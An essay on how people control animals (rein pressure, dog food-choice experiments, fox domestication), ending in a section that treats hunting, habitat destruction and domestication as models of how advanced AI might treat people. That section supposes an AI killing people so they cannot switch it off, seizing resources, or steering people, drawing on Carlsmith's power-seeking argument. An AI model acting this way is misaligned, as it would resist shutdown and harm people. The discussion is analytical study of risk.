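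Even fairly skilled riders vary in when they release the reins. In the study of ridden horses, nine riding students each rode the same eight horses and slowed them from a trot to a walk, eight times per horse. The riders released the reins during the change of gait in 70 per cent of 568 transitions, before it in 19 per cent, and after it in 11 per cent. Horses took about 0.28 seconds longer to respond when the release came early. Eisersiö and colleagues suggest that an early release may leave the horse unsure whether the rider wants a walk or just a slower trot. Slow responses could also lead to early releases, since they give the rider more time to let go before the horse responds.

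Releasing pressure early may be right for a young horse. The same paper cites an experiment with three- and four-year-olds in which some riders released the reins at the horse's first attempt to slow down and others waited until it was walking properly. Tension exceeded 30 newtons on each rein in 19 per cent of transitions when riders released early, and in 38 per cent when they waited. Warren-Smith and McGreevy report that a study of foals learning to walk on a lead similarly concluded that the handler should reward a new response as soon as it starts, but may do better to wait until the end when refining one the foal already knows. Nobody seems to know exactly how quick the trainer has to be, and experts recommend limits ranging from half a second to 30 seconds.

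### Teaching a dog to sit

A common way to teach a dog to sit is to hold food just above its nose and move it slowly back over its head. As the dog looks up to follow the food, its hindquarters usually go down, and the trainer gives it the food the moment it sits. If the trainer has to search a pocket first, the dog may have stood up again by the time the food arrives, and the trainer then rewards it for standing. *Timing of reinforcement during dog training*, a study of how long owners take to reward their dogs, notes that animals of other species can learn despite a delay, but that longer delays slow their learning.

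Many trainers deal with the delay by making a sound, such as a click, at the right moment and giving the food a little later. The animal first has to learn that the sound means food. *Teaching Direction Control in Horse Riding* recommends the same method for horses, with a clicker or a "tsk".

Once the dog sits reliably for the moving hand, the trainer says "sit" just before moving the hand. The dog soon learns that the word predicts the hand movement and the food, so it starts to sit when it hears the word, and the trainer can stop using the hand. Psychologists use the term classical conditioning for learning that one event predicts another. A cue is a word, touch or movement that the animal has learned to respond to in this way.

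A light cue can replace pressure in the same way. If a rider always sits more heavily just before tightening the reins, the horse can avoid the pressure by stopping when it feels the rider's weight shift. McGreevy describes this as how riders replace pressure with signals that previously meant nothing to the horse. For some horses in the stable aisle, the handler picking up the reins had evidently become such a cue.

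A cue taught with food may look the same to a spectator as one taught with pressure, but they predict different things for the animal. "Sit" predicts something the dog wants, while a rider's shift of weight predicts something the horse would rather avoid. A horse that stops at the lightest touch may rarely feel the bit press hard, but it learned to stop through that pressure.

Trainers can also combine the two kinds of reinforcement. Warren-Smith and McGreevy trained 20 horses to halt while a person walked behind them holding long reins. For half the horses, a device also squirted a teaspoonful of molasses water through a hole in the bit when the reins loosened. After three days of training, these horses stopped no sooner than the others, taking 3.4 seconds on average against 3.3. But they shook their heads up and down less often, 1.3 times per test against 3.1, which may mean they were more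 comfortable. The horses already knew how to halt, so there was little room for the molasses to speed them up.

### Which parts of training are social

Much of this training would work without a person. Warren-Smith and McGreevy mention experiments in which horses learned to avoid puffs of air, ponies learned to avoid electric shocks, and a remote-controlled car produced something close to Join-Up. Cattle, donkeys, camels and elephants also turn when someone pulls on a rein. According to McGreevy, they turn because it relieves the pressure on the mouth, nose or ear. Rein pressure is therefore a material means of control, and it relies on the same kind of learning that animals use to avoid thorn bushes. Like the threat of a whip, it is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Working for food isn't especially social either, since rats will press levers for it when alone in a box.

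Training by pressure can still be partly social, because a person's presence can act as the pressure. McGreevy writes that most untrained horses move away from people as they would from any predator, and that trainers turn these movements into useful ones. *No More Evasion* includes human presence, along with touch and noise, among the unpleasant things that a trainer can apply and then remove. When a trainer makes a horse step aside by walking towards its shoulder, and stops as soon as it moves, the control is social in the same broad sense as driving a single sheep. But the same review notes that well-taught responses to pressure can hold even when a horse is frightened and wants to run. Training then overrides the horse's evolved response to danger instead of using it.

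### Praise, touch and company

Training is more clearly social if a person's attention can serve as the reward, and dogs do seem to value attention. Erica Feuerbacher and Clive Wynne let dogs choose between different kinds of it. *Dog–Stranger Interactions Can Facilitate Canine Incursion into Wilderness* reports that both the pet dogs and the shelter dogs they studied preferred petting to spoken praise, and food to petting. Shelter dogs spent more time being petted than pet dogs did, perhaps because they got less petting from day to day.

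Dogs may value attention from a stranger much less. One study tested what would make free-ranging dogs follow an unfamiliar person on a long walk. Food worked best. Talking gently made little difference, and dogs that the stranger petted followed for a slightly shorter distance than dogs that got nothing, perhaps because they didn't want a stranger to touch them.

A dog that prefers food to petting may still find petting rewarding. In *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs*, dogs worked harder for food than for things like toys, but many still worked harder for a toy than for nothing. Petting might well give a similar result. If so, a trainer who has run out of treats could still use it as a reward.

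For horses the evidence is more mixed. Horses groom each other, often around the withers, the ridge between the shoulder blades. *Sensory Abilities of Horses and Their Importance for Equitation Science* reports that grooming there slows a horse's heart, and *Exploring the induction and measurement of positive affective state in equines* cites work in which horses preferred scratching there to scratching on the neck or face. But *The Way to a Man's Heart Is through His Stomach* reports that horses learned to stand still faster when rewarded with food than with grooming, and that the food-rewarded horses became more attached to people. By the sixth day, the groomed horses had done no better than untreated horses in an earlier study.

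The grooming may have been too short. *Visual attention, an indicator of human-animal relationships?* also found no benefit and used only five seconds of grooming, whereas the study that found the slower heartbeat used three minutes. A horse would also have trouble connecting a pleasant feeling that builds up over minutes with something it did at the start. The paper's main explanation is that touch matters less than food to a horse's survival, since adult horses touch each other only occasionally.

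Riders mostly reward their horses with a pat on the neck or a kind word, neither of which is much like the way horses groom each other. Warren-Smith and McGreevy class these as secondary reinforcers, which have no value to the horse until it learns to associate them with food or comfort. A pat would then work like the click in clicker training.

Animals may also value being near a person, particularly when they are afraid. In *From the Horse's Perspective*, a pilot study with 12 horses, the horses were more willing to approach a strange object when a handler was there. Dogs similarly explore more boldly when their owner is in the room. The horse study's result suggests that a handler's company reassures a horse, but a better test of company as a reward would be whether a horse will learn a new task to get it.

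### Leading dogs to the smaller portion

People can also influence a dog's choice without offering any reward for it. In the food-choice test, a dog chooses between a plate with one piece of food and a plate with several. It eats from the first plate it reaches, and the experimenter removes the other. Most dogs prefer the larger portion. A person then shows interest in the smaller one, and the dog chooses again. Earlier experiments found that many dogs lose their preference after seeing this, and that a stranger can mislead them about as well as their owner can.

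Marshall-Pescini, Passalacqua and colleagues (2012), in *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices Because They Are Sensitive*, tested what a person has to do to get a dog to choose the smaller of two portions of food. They analysed 137 pet dogs in nine groups, offering each dog a choice between one piece of food and six. Left to themselves, 73 per cent of the dogs chose the larger portion at least four times out of six. The experimenter then performed a different action at the smaller portion for each group, stepped back between the plates and turned away while the dog chose.

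Handling the food had the strongest effect. When the experimenter silently picked up the single piece and held it level with her mouth for five seconds, the dogs chose the larger portion less often than before. The same happened when she also looked back and forth between the dog and the food and said how good it was. Friendly talk and looks together, without handling, had a mild effect. These dogs chose the larger portion less often than dogs that nobody had tried to influence, but not clearly less often than they had before. Talk alone and looks alone made no clear difference. When she only walked up to the plate and looked at it, the dogs got better at choosing the larger portion, as undisturbed dogs did with practice.

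In another group, the experimenter moved an empty hand from the plate to her mouth. The dogs watched this as closely as they watched her handle the food, but the gesture did not change their choices, so attracting a dog's attention is not enough to mislead it. In another, a person hidden behind a screen lifted the food with a fishing rod and dropped it with a plop. This had no effect either, so the food's movement alone can't explain the result.

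Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest that dogs may take the handling as an invitation, as if the person were showing them which food is theirs, or may recognise grasping as a deliberate act. The first explanation seems a little more likely, because pet dogs have often seen a person pick up food and then give it to them, and handling alone did not sway dogs in earlier experiments with toys. An empty hand neither offers food nor grasps anything, so the experiment can't really separate the two explanations.

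Dogs can be easier to mislead after their owner has shown them affection. In *Dogs’ social susceptibility is differentially affected by various dog–Human interactions*, Kis, Tóth and colleagues (2024) gave 64 pet dogs one of four treatments for ten minutes, then let them choose between one food pellet and eight. Dogs whose owner had petted and talked to them chose the larger portion 2.25 fewer times out of six when an experimenter picked up and praised the smaller one. The drop was 1.29 for dogs petted by a stranger, 0.75 for dogs that people had ignored, and 0.68 for dogs that had been alone.

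The difference between dogs petted by their owner and dogs that were ignored was barely statistically significant, with 16 dogs in each group. But an earlier study by the same laboratory found almost the same averages, 2.22 and 0.79, which makes the difference more believable. The owner did the petting and a different person did the misleading, so the dogs weren't just returning a favour. Kis and colleagues think the hormone oxytocin may be responsible, although they did not measure it in this study.

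A dog's history also seems to matter. Therapy dogs, whose work involves being petted by strangers, were easier to mislead after their owner petted them (a drop of 1.61 choices) than after a stranger did (0.50). For dogs that had once lived in a shelter, the drop was about one choice whoever petted them.

These experiments come close to manipulation as defined earlier. The person triggers a response that usually serves a dog well, and the dog ends up with one piece of food when it could have had six. Kis and colleagues list similar mistakes. Dogs will go to an empty container that a person points at, although they find the food when smell is their only cue. They will also look in the wrong place for an object they watched someone hide elsewhere, if the person talked to them and looked at them in a certain way while hiding it. Such mistakes do little harm in a laboratory, and a pet that people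 feed probably gains more than it loses by following their signals.

### A car that fetches food

Dogs may follow people's signals because they see people as social partners. *An Investigation on Social Representations* (Abdai, Gergely and colleagues, 2015) tested whether dogs would also follow an object that behaved like a partner, in this case a remote-controlled model car. In the study, 79 pet dogs in Budapest chose between one piece of sausage and six.

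Each dog first made six free choices, then met one of four partners. In the helpful-car group, an experimenter put food inside a wire box that the dog couldn't get into. The car beeped, drove into the box, picked up the plate with a magnet and brought it to the dog. This happened six times. A second group saw much the same, except that the car beeped well before it reached the box and stopped half a metre from the dog, and the owner handed over the food. These changes were meant to weaken any link the dog made between the food and the car or its beep. In the unhelpful-car group, the car drove around the room for two minutes and fetched nothing. In the last group, an unfamiliar woman chatted with the owner and petted the dog for two minutes.

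The dogs then made six more choices. Before each one, the partner went to a plate, usually the one the dog had chosen less often. The woman squatted, lifted a piece of sausage to her mouth and said "Hmmm!" in a friendly voice. The car stopped behind the plate, beeped and drove back to the middle.

Only 43 of the 79 dogs had chosen the larger portion in at least four of their six free choices, a lower percentage than in earlier studies, and the main analysis covers only these 43. The p-values below give the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the partner had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

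| Partner | Dogs analysed | Change from free choices | Choices after the partner's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 11 | p < 0.001 | no clear preference |
| Helpful car | 11 | p = 0.030 | no clear preference |
| Helpful car, owner gives food | 11 | p = 0.039 | no clear preference |
| Unhelpful car | 10 | p = 0.231 | still preferred six pieces |

The helpful car therefore moved the dogs' choices to about chance level, but did not make them prefer the smaller portion. Abdai and colleagues conclude that after a short positive experience, dogs can treat even a car as a social partner.

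That conclusion assumes that the car's help made the difference, and the evidence for this is weak. The helpful car had a significant effect and the unhelpful car did not, but this doesn't show that their effects differed. A direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference (p = 0.171). The evidence of a difference between the unhelpful car and the car whose food came from the owner's hand was even weaker (p = 0.497). With only 10 or 11 dogs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

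A simpler explanation is that the dogs with a helpful car may have learned to follow it to food without seeing it as a partner. They had seen it drive to food six times, and each time they ate the food soon afterwards. Abdai and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but argue that a dog that connected the car with food should have approached the car itself, and only two dogs did so before making their first choice. They also cite studies in which dogs needed a few hundred trials to learn to find food by a marker placed next to it, or hadn't learned after 36. But those markers didn't move, whereas the car moved, beeped and had already delivered sausage. A comparison group that saw the car drive around while food arrived from somewhere else would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

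The woman influenced the dogs significantly more than any of the cars did, although she had not fed them. This may be more because she lifted the sausage with her hands, while the car could only stop behind it, than because she was human. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues had found that a person who only walked up to the plate didn't mislead dogs at all.

### When dogs go their own way

People are much less persuasive when the dog has a strong preference of its own. In *Human Expressions of Object Preference Affect Dogs’ Perceptual Focus*, Kubinyi, Szánthó and colleagues (2020) gave dogs a choice between a rubber ring, which all of them preferred, and a bracelet. In the first experiment, the owners of 12 dogs touched each object in turn, acting delighted with the bracelet and disgusted by the ring, and then told the dog to fetch. The dogs fetched the bracelet in only 2 of 41 retrievals.

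The owners' display did affect where dogs looked. In a second experiment, the researchers put both objects on a window sill, out of reach. When the owner had acted pleased with the ring, dogs looked at it 16.3 per cent of the time and at the bracelet 6.3 per cent. When the owner had acted pleased with the bracelet, dogs looked at both for about the same time. The dogs apparently noticed what their owners liked, but this wasn't enough to make them give up the toy.

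An earlier study had found that dogs do fetch what their owner likes, but it used two plastic bottles that the dogs had no reason to care about and rewarded them for the right choice. Kubinyi and colleagues gave no reward. They also argue that the food-choice experiments set a person's signals against the dog's judgement of which plate holds more, not against a firm preference. This may help explain why some dogs give up five pieces of sausage but hardly any give up a rubber ring. A dog still gets some sausage if it follows a person to the wrong plate, but it gets nothing it wanted if it brings the bracelet.

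Dogs can also learn that a particular person's signals are not worth following. Kubinyi and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment in which a person pointed to hidden food that the dogs liked less than the alternative. The dogs followed the pointing at first, but in later trials they increasingly chose the food they preferred. In *Dog’s Discrimination of Human Selfish and Generous Attitudes*, one person pointed to food and let the dogs eat it, while another pointed to food and kept it from them. The dogs later preferred to approach the generous person. That person also spoke more kindly and looked at the dogs more, so the food may not have been the only reason.

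Akiko Takaoka and colleagues in Japan reported a more direct test in 2015. A person pointed to a container that held food, and most dogs went to it. She then showed them the contents of both containers and pointed to the empty one. When she pointed to the container with food again, far fewer dogs went to it.

This wariness need not involve any idea of dishonesty. In 2009, researchers in Canada found that dogs learned to approach a person who stood by food more often than one who stood by an empty container, but the dogs learned much the same thing when coloured boxes replaced the people. The wariness may also be limited to one person. When Takaoka's group repeated their test with a new person in the last stage, the dogs followed her pointing as readily as they had followed the first person's at the start.

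## What breeding, fences and castration add to social control

People rarely control animals by social means alone. A dog that has learned to ignore its owner's pointing is still kept in the owner's home and eats what the owner buys. The table lists what people control in a farm flock and an ordinary riding horse, and what would happen without each means of control, to show how much each one contributes.

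| What people control | Usual means | Kind | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a flock goes | A dog, or a sheep at the front | Social | The farmer needs more helpers, food or fenced lanes |
| Where a flock stays | Fences | Material | Someone has to stay with it all day |
| One sheep, for shearing or medicine | Pens, a race, human hands | Material | The farmer can gather the flock but can't treat it |
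| Which rams breed, and when | Castration, separate fields | Material | The rams and ewes settle it themselves |
| Which ewe feeds an orphan | Transferred smell, sometimes a neck restraint | Social, with material help | People bottle-feed more lambs |
| Whether a horse stays | Fences, a stable | Material | It may leave, probably to join other horses |
| Whether a horse lets people catch it | Familiarity with people, food | Partly social | The owner has to corner it |
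| Stopping and turning a horse | Reins with a bit or halter | Material | The rider depends on voice and weight, which most horses learn alongside the reins |
| A male horse's behaviour near mares | Castration | Material | Owners usually keep him apart |

Some of these material means mainly save labour. The herders Shikano describes manage without fences because they spend the day with their animals. But social means alone are not enough to shear a sheep. Herders move a flock largely by social means, but rely mostly on material means for what they do to the animals when they get there. Riding depends even more on material means.

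Controlling an animal's whole food supply works only if a fence or door stops the animal from feeding itself, so it is a material means of control, unlike offering a bucket of grain.

### Bits and castration

A bit sits in the gap between a horse's front teeth and its premolars. *Champing at the Bit for Improvements*, a review of horse welfare in British equestrian sport, reports that riders have controlled horses mainly with bits for thousands of years. It also reports that bits can cause pain and sores, and that most horses show some aversion to them.

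A rider may not lose much control by replacing the bit with a halter, which is also a material means of control, at least in quiet conditions. Eisersiö and colleagues trained 20 horses to step backwards, and the horses did so with either one. When the researchers accounted for other behaviour, such as tossing the head, the horses responded faster and to a lighter pull with the bit. They were more often inattentive in the halter, and more often opened their mouths or moved their heads with the bit. The bit touched a strip about 15 millimetres wide and the halter one of 35, so the same pull pressed harder through the bit, and on more sensitive tissue. The experiment can't show how well a halter would stop a frightened horse in an open field, because the horses were in a stable aisle two metres wide and had few other places to go.

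Owners often keep stallions alone because they expect them to fight. In *Behaviour and Movement Activity of Stallions and Geldings in Group Housing*, Apitzsch, Handel and Krueger (2026) watched 18 stallions and 17 geldings (castrated males) that lived together in four groups in Germany. Over three days with each group, the researchers saw no injuries, and the stallions did not attack significantly more often than the geldings. The stallions showed more dominance and sexual behaviour, but also more friendly behaviour.

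These groups had been together for at least three months, so their owners had probably already removed any horse that caused trouble. There were also no mares in sight. *Influence of Loading Density and Gender on the Welfare and Meat Quality* cites earlier work in which castration made aggression rarer and milder. Both findings could be right if castration matters most when there are mares to compete for. An owner can avoid castrating a stallion by keeping mares away from him, which requires a fence.

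### Killing the wildest animals first

Castration also lets people choose which males become fathers. Selective breeding means letting some animals reproduce more than others, so that later generations inherit more of the traits people prefer. It is a third kind of means because it changes the instincts people will rely on in the animals' descendants, without controlling the animals alive today. People carry it out by material means, such as cages, castration and slaughter.

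Herders can breed tamer animals without intending to. Galton noted that the wildest members of a flock escaped and were lost for good, and that when herders needed to kill an animal, they chose one of the wilder ones that remained. The cattle that seldom ran away, kept the herd together and led it home lived longest and left the most offspring. Galton wrote that he had constantly watched herders in southern Africa cull their animals this way, and he thought the practice had gone on since the earliest times.

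Galton gave no figures, and herders also choose animals for slaughter by age, sex and condition. If he was right, killing the strays first would have favoured animals that stick together as well as calm ones, so some of the flocking that a sheepdog exploits may result from earlier herders' choices. The process works only if tameness is partly inherited, which Galton assumed.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

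In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Novosibirsk, Siberia, to find out what happens when people breed animals only for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who joined him at the start and later led the work, described its first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). She reports that Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia.

When a fox pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. The researchers tested each pup both in a cage and loose among other pups, where it could go to the person or to another fox, and repeated the tests monthly until it was six or seven months old. They then put it in one of three classes: the lowest for foxes that fled or bit, the middle for those that tolerated handling, and the highest for those that wagged their tails and whined at people. By the 1990s,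 the researchers were letting only 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. To select for inherited tameness, they did not train the foxes and kept contact with people brief.

In the sixth generation, the breeders had to add a higher tameness class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* puts the elite at 2 per cent of that generation. Trut reports 18 per cent in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by 1999.

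The researchers also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos, to separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to a person. Most of the variation had other causes, but a genetic share of that size is ample for Galton's process to work.

Breeding also changed the foxes' early development. Unselected pups first showed fear at six weeks, and selected pups at nine weeks or later. The selected pups responded to sounds two days earlier and opened their eyes a day earlier. Breeding had therefore lengthened their socialisation period, which makes social control easier. Their stress hormones also rose at a later age. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that by the fifteenth generation, levels of these hormones were about half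 those in wild foxes.

### The dispute over domestication syndrome

Some of the selected foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails. Biologists since Darwin have noticed such traits in many domestic species, and now call the set domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought selection for tameness caused all these traits, because genes that regulate hormones also affect how the body develops. In a more recent version of the idea, the link is the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that contribute to the adrenal glands, the coat's pigment and the jaw.

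The main criticism concerns the foxes' origin. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. The farmers selected for unusual coats, and experts of the time believed that docile foxes bred better. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, with a fox in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Some Canadian farm foxes already had white spots and floppy ears.

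The selected foxes in Siberia also differed less from the unselected ones than the photographs suggest. White spotting occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, but ears that stayed floppy beyond three weeks occurred in only 0.23 and 0.17 per cent respectively. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that tamer individuals were more likely to have white spots or floppy ears. Both populations descended from few animals, so chance could explain even large differences between them.

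Some of the replies are persuasive. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder answered that finding signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes can't show that there is no syndrome, according to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023). *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* objects that Lord and colleagues' criteria were so strict that they excluded traits most domestic animals share. But neither reply shows that breeding for tameness produced the floppy ears.

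The dispute matters less to the question of control, because Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in behaviour and social development. They object to the popular story that Belyaev turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. Decades of farming had already removed foxes that couldn't breed in captivity. When Belyaev's institute tried the same thing with wild river otters, only 8 of 50 captured animals contributed to the next generation, and the researchers eventually gave up.

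Gleeson and Wilson argue that the syndrome arises because keeping animals changes which ones leave offspring, even if nobody chooses the tame ones. Captive females have less choice of mates, males compete less, food and predators change, and mothers are under more stress. If Gleeson and Wilson are right, fences and castration alter a breed as well as controlling the animals alive at the time.

### Genetic evidence from horses and dogs

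Ancient DNA suggests roughly when people began to change the temperament of horses. Science News Explores' *Horses became gentle and easy to ride thanks to two gene mutations* describes research that examined 266 places in horse genomes and found strong signs of selection at nine genes. One of them, ZFPM1, came under selection about 5,000 years ago. *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* reports that mice become anxious when this gene doesn't work.

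Selection near a second gene, GSDMC, began about 4,750 years ago, and the favoured variant was common by about 4,150 years ago, according to *Integrative Advances in Equine Genomics*. GSDMC affects body shape, and mice with the altered version have flatter spines and better coordination. *Animal domestication*, a statement from CNRS, the French research organisation behind much of this work, says that selection on this gene made horses easier to ride, but that a behavioural mutation only "probably" made them more docile. That caution seems right, because disabling a gene in mice is weak evidence of what a slightly different version does in horses.

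Herding dogs show more clearly how breeding can reshape an instinct. Wolves stalk, chase and kill. *Holding back the genes* points out that border collies and Australian cattle dogs stalk and chase without killing. It also describes handling tests that frightened every basenji pup but only 38 per cent of cocker spaniel pups.

The genes behind this are less certain. *Strong selection for behavioural resilience in Australian stock working dogs* (Arnott, Peek and colleagues, 2015) compared working Kelpies with Kelpies from a separate pedigree register with the same ancestors. It found strong selection in the working dogs in a stretch of DNA that contains fear-related genes. *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog* found that working and show dogs formed two genetic groups that differed in boldness. Science Media Centre's *Herding dogs’ genetic pawprint* describes a comparison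 of 12 herding breeds with 91 others, which linked eight genes in border collies to memory, movement and social behaviour. One of the researchers told Cosmos, in *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything*, that the evidence was "suggestive, not conclusive".

Breeding also only partly determines how any one dog behaves. Baisas, in *How breeding dogs for certain traits may have altered their brains*, mentions a survey of more than 18,000 dogs in which breed explained only 9 per cent of behaviour. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* reports that inherited differences accounted for between 7 and 20 per cent of the variation in behavioural traits among guide-dog Labradors. Most dogs in the survey had presumably never worked sheep, so its result is weak evidence about herding. Still, a collie pup inherits only a tendency to herd,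 and the farmer who buys it has to train it.

### Zebras, deer, cats and elephants

If breeding can change an animal this much, the social life of its wild ancestor may matter less than Diamond thought. Plains zebras live in bands much like those of feral horses, yet nobody has domesticated them, so the right social structure is not enough. Diamond blames their temper, because adult zebras bite and are hard to lasso. Individuals can be trained, though, and Walter Rothschild drove a carriage pulled by zebras through London in the 1890s. A few dozen generations of selection might domesticate them, but apparently no one has tried anything like the fox experiment with zebras.

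Many deer also live in herds, but people have domesticated few deer species. Diamond attributes this partly to the fact that males of many herding species become territorial in the breeding season. Yet farmers in New Zealand have kept red deer since the 1970s, starting with wild-caught animals. They rely on high fences, which suggests that physical means can make up for much unsuitable social behaviour.

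Cats are one of the most common domestic animals, even though they descend from a mostly solitary wildcat. People control what a cat eats, whether it can go outside and often whether it can breed, but they have very little control over where it goes outdoors. Wild foxes usually live in pairs and have no herd in which a person could take the top rank, but people have still bred foxes that seek human company.

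People control working elephants without having domesticated them. Asian elephants live in close family groups, and handlers have used them for hauling and war for thousands of years, but most working elephants have come from the wild or from matings that people did not choose. An elephant takes more than a decade to mature, which makes breeding slow and expensive. Handlers have traditionally trained elephants with ropes, chains and a hooked stick, along with food and long companionship. Galton thought the elephant was the only animal whose first domestication required an advanced civilisation.

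Across these cases, whether a species is social does not reliably predict whether people can control it. Social life matters more for how many animals one person can manage, though elephants are an exception because each usually has its own handler.

### Three routes into domestication

In 2012 Zeder described three main ways animals became domesticated. In the first, animals began living near people of their own accord, drawn by waste, stored grain or the mice that ate the grain. Dogs, cats and probably chickens were domesticated this way. Animals that were slower to flee could feed for longer, so the population may have grown tamer before anyone tried to control it. Red foxes may be at this stage in some places today. Lord and colleagues mention foxes that use cat doors to reach dens under houses.

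Sheep, goats and cattle followed a second route, which began with hunting. People who depended on wild herds started to manage them, for example by sparing females, and gradually took control of their movements and breeding. On the third route, people who already kept livestock set out to domesticate another species for a purpose such as transport. Zeder's examples include donkeys and camels.

She also put horses on this third route, but the horses at Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan from about 3500 to 3100 BCE, look more like prey that hunters learned to manage. *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* (Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd, 2026) reports that the people there had no domestic animals except dogs and horses, and that horses made up 99 per cent of the animal remains from their meals.

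### Mutual benefit and control

Zeder defines domestication as a partnership in which one species takes over much of another's care and reproduction to secure something it wants, and the second species gains an advantage over its relatives outside the partnership. By that standard, domestic animals have done very well. The world's cattle now weigh more than all wild mammals combined, while the aurochs, their wild ancestor, is extinct.

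This counts descendants, which may mean little to a bullock slaughtered at eighteen months. Comparing domesticated animals with wild ones also overstates the benefits of domestication, because people made life in the wild much worse. Galton suggested that wild herds disappeared partly because they mingled with tame ones. People absorbed some of the wild animals and killed others, using tame cattle as cover to get close.

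Mutual benefit doesn't rule out control, since Zeder's definition includes substantial human influence over how the animals breed. The partnership view is most convincing for animals that could leave and chose to stay, such as the first cats around grain stores. It is much less convincing for a ewe in a fenced field, even if she is safer there than a wild mouflon on a hillside.

### Whether social means came first

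On the first route, people probably had no control over the animals at first, because the animals came and went as they liked. Once people started to rear pups or kittens, they could easily control them by social means. The order is harder to establish for sheep and cattle, because driving a herd leaves few traces, while walls and pens can survive for thousands of years. Hunters in the Near East drove gazelles between long stone walls into enclosures, so people there knew how to use a herd's flight together with a barrier.

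Horses provide the best evidence that people used material means of control early in domestication. Anthony and colleagues argue that people at Botai corralled and milked horses and may have ridden them. When a horse chews on a bit, it wears down the front edge of a lower premolar. Researchers compared 177 teeth from wild and ancient horses that had never worn a bit with 81 from horses that had, and found that wear of three millimetres or more was strongly associated with bits. At Botai, 5 of the 19 measurable teeth had at least that much wear, which Anthony and colleagues attribute to gritty rope. Other archaeologists reject this interpretation and think the Botai horses were wild animals that people hunted. The Botai horses also belonged to a different lineage from modern ones. But if Anthony and colleagues are right, some people were putting ropes in horses' mouths before selection near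 ZFPM1 had made horses calmer.

Social control therefore came before other methods for some species at most, and it has probably never been enough for livestock. People can lead an animal, or keep it nearby for a while, through its instincts alone. They need other methods to keep it when it wants to leave, to choose its mate or to kill it.

The closest example to purely social control in these sources may come from south-western Australia in the early nineteenth century. Galton quotes an account of Aboriginal people at King George's Sound who took one or two pups from a wild litter and reared them to help in the hunt. They trained the dogs little. When food ran short, a dog would leave to find its own, and it generally came back after a few days.

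## Hunting, habitat destruction and domestication as models of AI and people

A well-known argument about artificial intelligence starts from people's power over other species. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a version that uses chimpanzees. What happens to chimpanzees now depends largely on humans, because of human intelligence rather than strength. If chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to create humans, they would have had good reason to be careful. People who may soon build machines more intelligent than themselves should be careful for the same reason.

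Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. People's control over other species is also limited, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. One person without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The objection Carlsmith gives most weight is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. He isn't sure this control will be enough.

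He still thinks the risk is serious, for a reason that doesn't depend on chimpanzees. Power helps with almost any objective, so an AI that makes plans may try to gain and keep it, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated about a 5 per cent chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

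### Three ways people have used their power

The argument leaves open what the more intelligent party does with its power. People have hunted some species, destroyed the habitat of others and domesticated a few. Each could be a model of what AI might do to people.

| | Hunting | Habitat destruction | Domestication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the stronger party wants | The animal's body, or the animal out of the way | Land or other resources that the animal uses | The animal's work, products or company |
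| How it gets this | Weapons and traps, sometimes helped by the herd's own flight | Clearing, draining or building on the land | Social means, along with fences, food and control of breeding |
| What it needs to know | Where the animal goes and how it escapes | Nothing about the animal | What the animal follows, fears and wants |
| How long it takes | Minutes for one animal, often centuries for a species | Years to centuries | Seconds to months to steer or tame one animal, many generations to change a population |
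| Whether the weaker party survives | The individual dies, but the species may survive | Often not, unless it can live elsewhere | Usually, as a population, while it is useful |
| How the weaker party can resist | By fleeing, hiding or fighting | Hardly at all, except by moving away | By refusing or escaping, though people then breed from the animals that resist least |

In the hunting model, an AI kills people on purpose, perhaps because they might switch it off. In the habitat model, it takes land, energy or materials that people need, without considering the effect on people. In the domestication model, it keeps people alive and gets them to do what it needs.

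The models overlap. Hunters who drove gazelles between stone walls relied on the herd fleeing together, so hunting can also exploit social instincts. And domestication can include killing, since farmers send much of their livestock to slaughter.

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) argue in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* that domestication required a theory of animal behaviour, long-term planning and communication between species. That fits modern breeding and training, but people probably didn't plan to domesticate dogs, sheep or cattle. An AI might need to know a great deal about a person to steer them at a particular moment, but a population could become easier to steer without anyone planning it.

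Bouneffouf and his colleagues at IBM propose a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats agents weaker than itself. One of their examples is a household robot in charge of a cleaning robot, a faulty toy and a simulated pet. They score the AI from 0 to 1 on how much it uses the weaker agents for its own goals, controls what they do, cares for them without direct benefit to itself, and puts its own survival first. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on everything except care, which requires a more moderate score.

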